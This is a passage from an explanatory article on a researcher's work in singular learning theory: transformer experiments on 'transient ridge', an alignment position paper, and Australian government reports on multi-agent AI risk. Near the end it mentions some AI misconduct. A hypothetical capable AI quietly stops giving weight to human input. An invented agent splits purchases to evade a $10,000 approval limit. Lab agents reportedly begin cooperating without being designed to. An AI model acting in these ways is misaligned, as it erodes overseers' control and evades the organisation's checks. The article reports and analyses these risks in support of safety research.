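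In the companion post, the researchers wrote that the stages validated "a major prediction of SLT". They were more cautious in the journal text, describing "suggestive evidence" of a link between the geometry of the loss and the network's development. Results from two networks can't support a much stronger claim. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, again including Carroll, presented the language-model results separately in *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*.

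### Carroll's 2025 paper on transient ridge

The 2024 preprint also contained a second method for finding stages, based on changes in the network's outputs. The group removed it from the journal version and developed it in a paper that Carroll led, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), with Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet. The paper studies a case where a network learns a general solution and then replaces it with a memorised one.

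The setting is again in-context linear regression. Each task is a vector t of eight numbers, and each sequence contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y equals t·x plus noise of variance 0.125. Before training, Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks at random from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. They trained separate transformers for values of M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and another with a new task for every sequence (M = ∞). Each transformer had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, started from the same initial weights, and trained for 150,000 steps.

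There are two natural ways to solve the problem. Ridge regression finds the vector that best fits the pairs seen so far, while shrinking it somewhat towards zero:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the earlier inputs and outputs and σ² is the noise variance. This works equally well on tasks the network has never met, and no method does better when M is infinite. The other method, discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE), requires the network to have memorised the M training tasks. It takes a weighted average of them, in which each task has weight

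exp(−(sum of squared errors on the pairs so far) / 2σ²).

For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution.

A simpler example shows the difference. Each task has one number instead of eight, and the only training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1. The network sees a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates t as 0.8/1.125, or about 0.71. The dMMSE weights are 0.85 for t = 1 and about 0.000002 for t = −1, so its estimate is almost exactly 1. This estimate is better if the sequence uses a training task. But if the sequence uses a new task with t = 0.8, further examples bring ridge regression closer to 0.8, while dMMSE stays near 1.

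Raventós and colleagues had shown that fully trained transformers behave like dMMSE when M is small and like ridge regression when M is large. Panwar and colleagues then noticed that, for some intermediate values of M, performance on new tasks first improves and later gets worse. Carroll and colleagues named this "transient ridge" and studied it in detail.

When the network was trained on 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of dMMSE. The loss was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and about 14,700 steps with 128. With very few tasks, the network went straight to dMMSE. With 362 or more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up between the two. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

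A network in the transient range keeps improving on the tasks it trains on while it loses the ability to handle new ones, so testing it only on familiar tasks would show steady progress.

Carroll and colleagues tracked this change in the networks' outputs by recording each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at about 2,200 points in training. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The first two directions captured 27.5% of the variation, and the second corresponded closely to the difference between ridge regression and dMMSE, although the researchers had not supplied either method to the analysis. As M rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression on their way to dMMSE. Principal component analysis can produce similar bends from a random walk, so the researchers trusted these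 only because they coincided with the turning points in the loss on new tasks.

### Why would a network learn the worse solution first?

Carroll and colleagues proposed that the network's solution depends on a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and that the balance shifts during training. Accuracy explains why the network ends up with dMMSE, the more accurate solution, but not why ridge regression, the simpler one, appears first. A preference for simplicity, which Panwar and colleagues had suggested, does not explain why ridge regression later disappears. The trade-off is the same one Carroll described in his thesis.

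The proposal also explains how M affects the switch. As M grows, dMMSE becomes more like ridge regression, so its advantage in loss shrinks, and memorising the tasks requires a more complex solution. Both changes should delay the switch. In the earlier example with solutions A and B, halving B's advantage in loss from 0.02 to 0.01 moves the changeover from about 3,230 data points to about 7,090, even with the same difference in complexity. With very few tasks, dMMSE should be simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should not pass through ridge regression first.

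The loss measurements fit this account. The gap in loss between the two ideal methods narrowed as M increased, and the trained networks came close to the loss of the method they had adopted. The LLC measurements partly fit it. For networks that ended at dMMSE, the LLC rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the transient behaviour began. This crossing is the paper's best evidence, because accuracy alone gives no reason to expect it there.

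But above M = 32, the LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the networks may have learned dMMSE only incompletely. Above the threshold, no network reaches dMMSE, so its LLC cannot be measured there, and it remains an assumption that memorising so many tasks would be much more complex. The sampling chains for the final networks at low M, which supply estimates for dMMSE, had also not fully settled. The drift was below 2% in 22 of the 25 cases the researchers checked, which is probably too small to create the overall trend. A stricter standard test suggested that most of the chains were far from converged, but the researchers set it aside as too sensitive to tiny changes.

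They also looked for the switch within individual training runs. For some of the smaller values of M in the transient range, the LLC jumped at about the time the network turned away from ridge regression, as the explanation predicts. For larger values the jump was weak or absent. The LLC was falling in all the networks at around that time, which may have hidden the change.

Other researchers have explained similar reversals in classification tasks more concretely. In Chan and colleagues' account, in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes, and memorisation overtakes it once the network has seen enough examples of them. Carroll and colleagues offered a more general principle that could apply across tasks, but they did not specify the mechanism. They used the free energy formula only to predict the direction of each effect. The formula does not give the training step at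 which a network should switch, and they assumed that the smaller terms it omits cancel out.

The networks that never leave ridge regression are the largest gap in the explanation. Under the formula, the more accurate solution should always win eventually, whatever its complexity. Carroll and colleagues considered four reasons why this might not happen in practice:

- **Capacity.** The network may be too small to implement dMMSE well enough for it to be worthwhile. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. But 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the main network had 2.65 million parameters, so storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle.
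- **Too little training.** The switch may simply come later. Yet with 256 tasks, performance on new tasks peaked at about step 29,700 of 150,000, which left plenty of time for a switch.
- **Loss of flexibility.** The threshold roughly coincides with the general fall in the LLC. In the earlier regression model, many weights went to zero during such a fall, and this might make further change difficult.
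- **A real difference from Bayesian learning.** Gradient descent may follow some other principle, in which loss and the LLC matter but do not combine as they do in the posterior.

They did not settle on any of these. The third at least suggests preventing the weights from collapsing to see whether the switch becomes easier to observe, an experiment they left for future work.

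## Gradient Institute and work on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Gradient Institute has a much broader remit than Timaeus. It helps governments, companies and charities decide how to use AI safely, and sells no AI products. It opened in 2019 and has its office at the University of Sydney. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, its staff wrote national guidance on AI adoption with the government's National AI Centre and gave 45 education sessions that year. The insurer IAG has given it grants since it began.

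Carroll's main task at Gradient is to use SLT to build tools for AI safety assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is safe enough to rely on. According to his Gradient Institute profile, he also helps turn ethical principles for AI into practice and facilitates courses. The profile does not describe a finished tool. The impact report mentions one project that fits the aim, a collaboration with Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute on detecting a model's abilities before they show up in use. Gradient planned to publish the project in 2026, but the report does not name the people who worked on it.

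Carroll probably joined Gradient Institute between February and September 2024. The institute's notice of his arrival is undated, but he was still independent in February, and by 27 September the announcement of a conference in Sydney gave his affiliation as "Gradient Institute and Timaeus".

### The Australian AI Safety Forum

That conference was the first Australian AI Safety Forum, held on 7 and 8 November 2024. Carroll posted the announcement on LessWrong, served on the organising committee and answered applicants' questions. The announcement and Gradient Institute's later account, both titled *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, differ on one of the six committee members, but both list Carroll, Murfet and Tiberio Caetano, Gradient's chief scientist.

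The organisers wanted to build an AI safety community in Australia, so they prioritised applicants with Australian connections. They planned a first day of talks and panels, with an introduction to the technical and policy sides of AI safety, and a second day of workshops on what Australia could contribute internationally. According to the Digital Sciences Initiative's *Australian AI Safety Forum* page, the discussions ranged from mathematics to law and centred on an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. A second forum in July 2026 drew 329 participants and was roughly three times the size of the first, according to Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications* page.

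### Why alignment might need a theory of training data

In February 2025 Carroll and seven co-authors published a position paper that explains why a theory like SLT might matter for safety. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers cannot reliably align advanced AI until they understand how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Three of the other authors share the main credit. Carroll is listed seventh, and the paper does not specify his contribution.

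The argument starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. For example, ridge regression and dMMSE, the two methods in Carroll's transformer experiments, can give nearly the same answers on familiar tasks but very different answers on new ones.

The next premise is that patterns in the data shape the structure a network develops. There is decent evidence for this in simple cases. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and small language models learn which tokens tend to follow each other before they form induction circuits.

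Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues then claim that differences in internal structure explain differences in generalisation, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the mathematical connection. In one sense the claim has to be true, since a network's architecture and parameters fix its output for every input. The substantive claim is that researchers can find a description of the structure that is simpler than the full list of parameters and still predicts what the network will do.

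Finally, most alignment methods change the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or train it on people's preferences between answers. Either way, they change the model's structure only indirectly, and they don't know in advance how that structure will behave in unfamiliar conditions. If all these premises hold, good test results are not enough to show that a model will remain safe after deployment.

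### Can good data still produce the wrong solution?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further and argue that a model could learn the wrong behaviour even from data that specifies the right behaviour perfectly. They use the free energy formula from Carroll's thesis. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher loss than a complicated one. The posterior prefers the simple solution as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

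For solutions A and B in the earlier example, the right-hand side is 8/0.02 = 400, which gives the same changeover at about 3,230 data points. Suppose B is the behaviour the developers want, and A is a shortcut that gives the same answers in most cases but ignores some exceptions. B fits the data better, but a learner with only 2,000 examples would still settle on A.

The authors think human values are especially vulnerable to this, because they involve so many exceptions and fine distinctions that a rule that ignores those could be much simpler. Compressing a model to run on a phone might make the problem worse, since compression usually trades some accuracy for simplicity.

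They cite Carroll's transformer experiments as evidence that gradient descent can behave like the posterior here. Those networks approached the simpler solution first, but that solution was ridge regression, which handles new tasks better. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect the simpler solution to be the misaligned one. The experiments also offer limited support for the worry that a model might stay with a shortcut permanently. Some networks stayed with ridge regression, but the free energy formula could not explain why.

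A separate worry is that a model may learn a real pattern that people would rather it didn't act on. Murfet gives the example of a highly capable AI that learns from its data that humans make comparatively poor decisions. It might gradually stop giving weight to human input without openly refusing it, leaving people with formal control but no real influence.

### Objections to the position paper

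The authors consider the objection that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison makes it plausible that theory matters more under extreme conditions. But engineers could learn from an exploded boiler and build a better one, so the comparison supports theory *before* deployment only if, as the authors take for granted, some AI failures would be too serious to learn from.

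A harder objection to answer is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach, in which case researchers should work on policy and safeguards around deployed systems instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts, have found a lot of interpretable structure in large language models, but they concede it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is unattainable. The objection has force even if all the paper's premises are true, because it concerns where effort would do the most good. The premises also don't rule out making a poorly understood system acceptably safe by limiting what it can do.

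The paper proposes two lines of research: interpretability, or learning to "read" a network's structure, and patterning, or learning to "write" it by choosing the training data. Wang and Murfet, two of its authors, used the second name for a 2026 conference paper, *Patterning*, which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites. In Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, Murfet, Hoogland and their co-founders later wrote that SLT might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for, which they hope other alignment research can supply.

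### Risks from groups of AI agents

Organisations are already deploying AI without the theory that the position paper calls for. *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), Carroll's other publication with Gradient that year, is about what they can do in the meantime. The Australian government commissioned it, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates its publication to 29 July. Carroll is the third of four authors. Alistair Reid, Gradient's head of research engineering, led the study, according to InnovationAus' *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*.

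Agents built on large language models use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consider several such agents working together under the control of one organisation. They argue that agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group, and describe six ways this can happen, each with an invented example.

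| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Other agents build on one agent's mistake | A misread sales chart leads to huge orders for materials |
| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently | One agent calls a damaged substation "stable"; another tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
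| Monoculture collapse | Agents that share a model share its blind spots | Five fraud detectors all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce a colleague's error | A planning panel goes along with the first agent's one-sided marketing strategy |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent ignores what the others know or will do | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price so far that nobody buys it |
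| Mixed motives | Agents' separate goals conflict | A stock-ordering agent splits its purchases into $9,999 orders to stay under a $10,000 approval limit |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look identical from outside, since in both cases every agent confidently gives the same wrong answer, but they need different tests. Analysts can check for the shared blind spots behind monoculture collapse by giving each agent the same cases separately and seeing whether they make the same mistakes. They can check for conformity bias by comparing an agent's answers when it works alone with its answers after it sees invented replies from other agents.

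Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages: simplified simulations, a realistic but isolated environment, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and monitoring of the system in full use. Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before, and analysts should investigate any mismatch before they continue. This exposes many problems while they are still easy to fix. However, the extra oversight in a pilot can hide failures that appear once that oversight is reduced.

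Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is three, the estimate is 6%. There is no formula for the factor, so analysts choose it by judging how realistic the simulation is. The method can't estimate the rate of a failure that never appears in simulation, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. To find rare failures, they recommend provoking them, for instance by adding a faulty agent or cutting off a tool.

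### A worked case: the misread chart

The example of a cascading failure involves a manufacturer that uses four agents to forecast demand, buy materials, plan production and arrange transport. The forecasting agent is good at analysing markets but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The buying agent orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. The planning agent moves workers from other products and books overtime, and the transport agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions of dollars.

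The analysis of this risk starts with what each agent must do well to prevent it. The forecasting agent has to read charts accurately. The buying and planning agents have to notice that an order is ten times its usual size, and the transport agent has to check whether the factory could make that many units. A single successful check would stop the cascade, so testing only the agent that misread the chart would be a mistake.

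Analysts would then measure these abilities by testing the forecasting agent on charts with different styles, scales and image quality, and the other agents on past orders. Next they would look for weak points by writing the same number in different formats, such as "105K", "105,000" and "105 000". The suggested formats don't include a decimal number of thousands like the "10.5K" that caused the error, so analysts would need to add one.

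They would also insert the error into an isolated simulation and add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. They would then show the resulting plans to a human supply-chain manager and time how long the manager took to trace the problem back to the chart. This last test is useful because even a correct warning is of little use if nobody can find the cause in time. The case is only a plan and includes no results showing how many failures the method catches.

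Almost none of this depends on SLT. Reid and colleagues recommend treating language models as black boxes for now, and consider methods for examining their internals promising but underdeveloped. They focus on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones because they thought unreliability caused most of the risk to organisations at the time. According to the impact report, major Australian organisations have used the work to set up governance checklists, and the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* refers to it.

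### The 2026 report on agents across organisations

The 2025 report left out agents that belong to different organisations, where nobody controls the whole system. Carroll and four Gradient colleagues studied that problem the following year in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The title page, dated 10 August 2026, credits him. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study and released it as the first publication of the new Australian AI Safety Institute.

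The report divides deployments into three tiers: singular governance, federated governance and open environments (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*). For each tier, the authors examine what can go wrong, which controls might help and who could apply them. Who could apply the controls matters more here than in the 2025 study, because a company can retest or switch off its own agents but usually can't do the same to a supplier's.

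Even an organisation that controls all its agents may not know which of them are interacting. Later in 2026, Gradient Institute described agents in leading AI laboratories that were each meant to work alone but had found one another and begun to cooperate. The 2025 method assumes that an organisation has designed its agents to interact, so the organisation would need a way to detect unplanned groups before it could use the method to assess them.

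### Carroll's position after the launch of Resolution

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, dated 10 August, lists Carroll under Gradient Institute on its title page, and is the latest dated evidence of his position. The institute's undated staff page also lists him as a researcher. Timaeus, his other funder, had changed considerably by August because several of its leading researchers had helped found Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch on 15 June, when the organisation was still called Sequent.

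Resolution announced that other researchers from Timaeus joined its founders, but did not name them. Carroll was not a founder, but he could have been one of these researchers. The August report is better evidence that he stayed at Gradient, though he could also have had a second affiliation.

No public statement explains how the move affected the joint funding of his post. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names that philanthropic funder as Resolution's only initial source of money. The grant consists of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and includes a small budget for outside research. The announcement does not mention Gradient Institute. Gradient's undated profile of Carroll still describes the post as jointly funded by Timaeus, but it may describe the arrangement before June.
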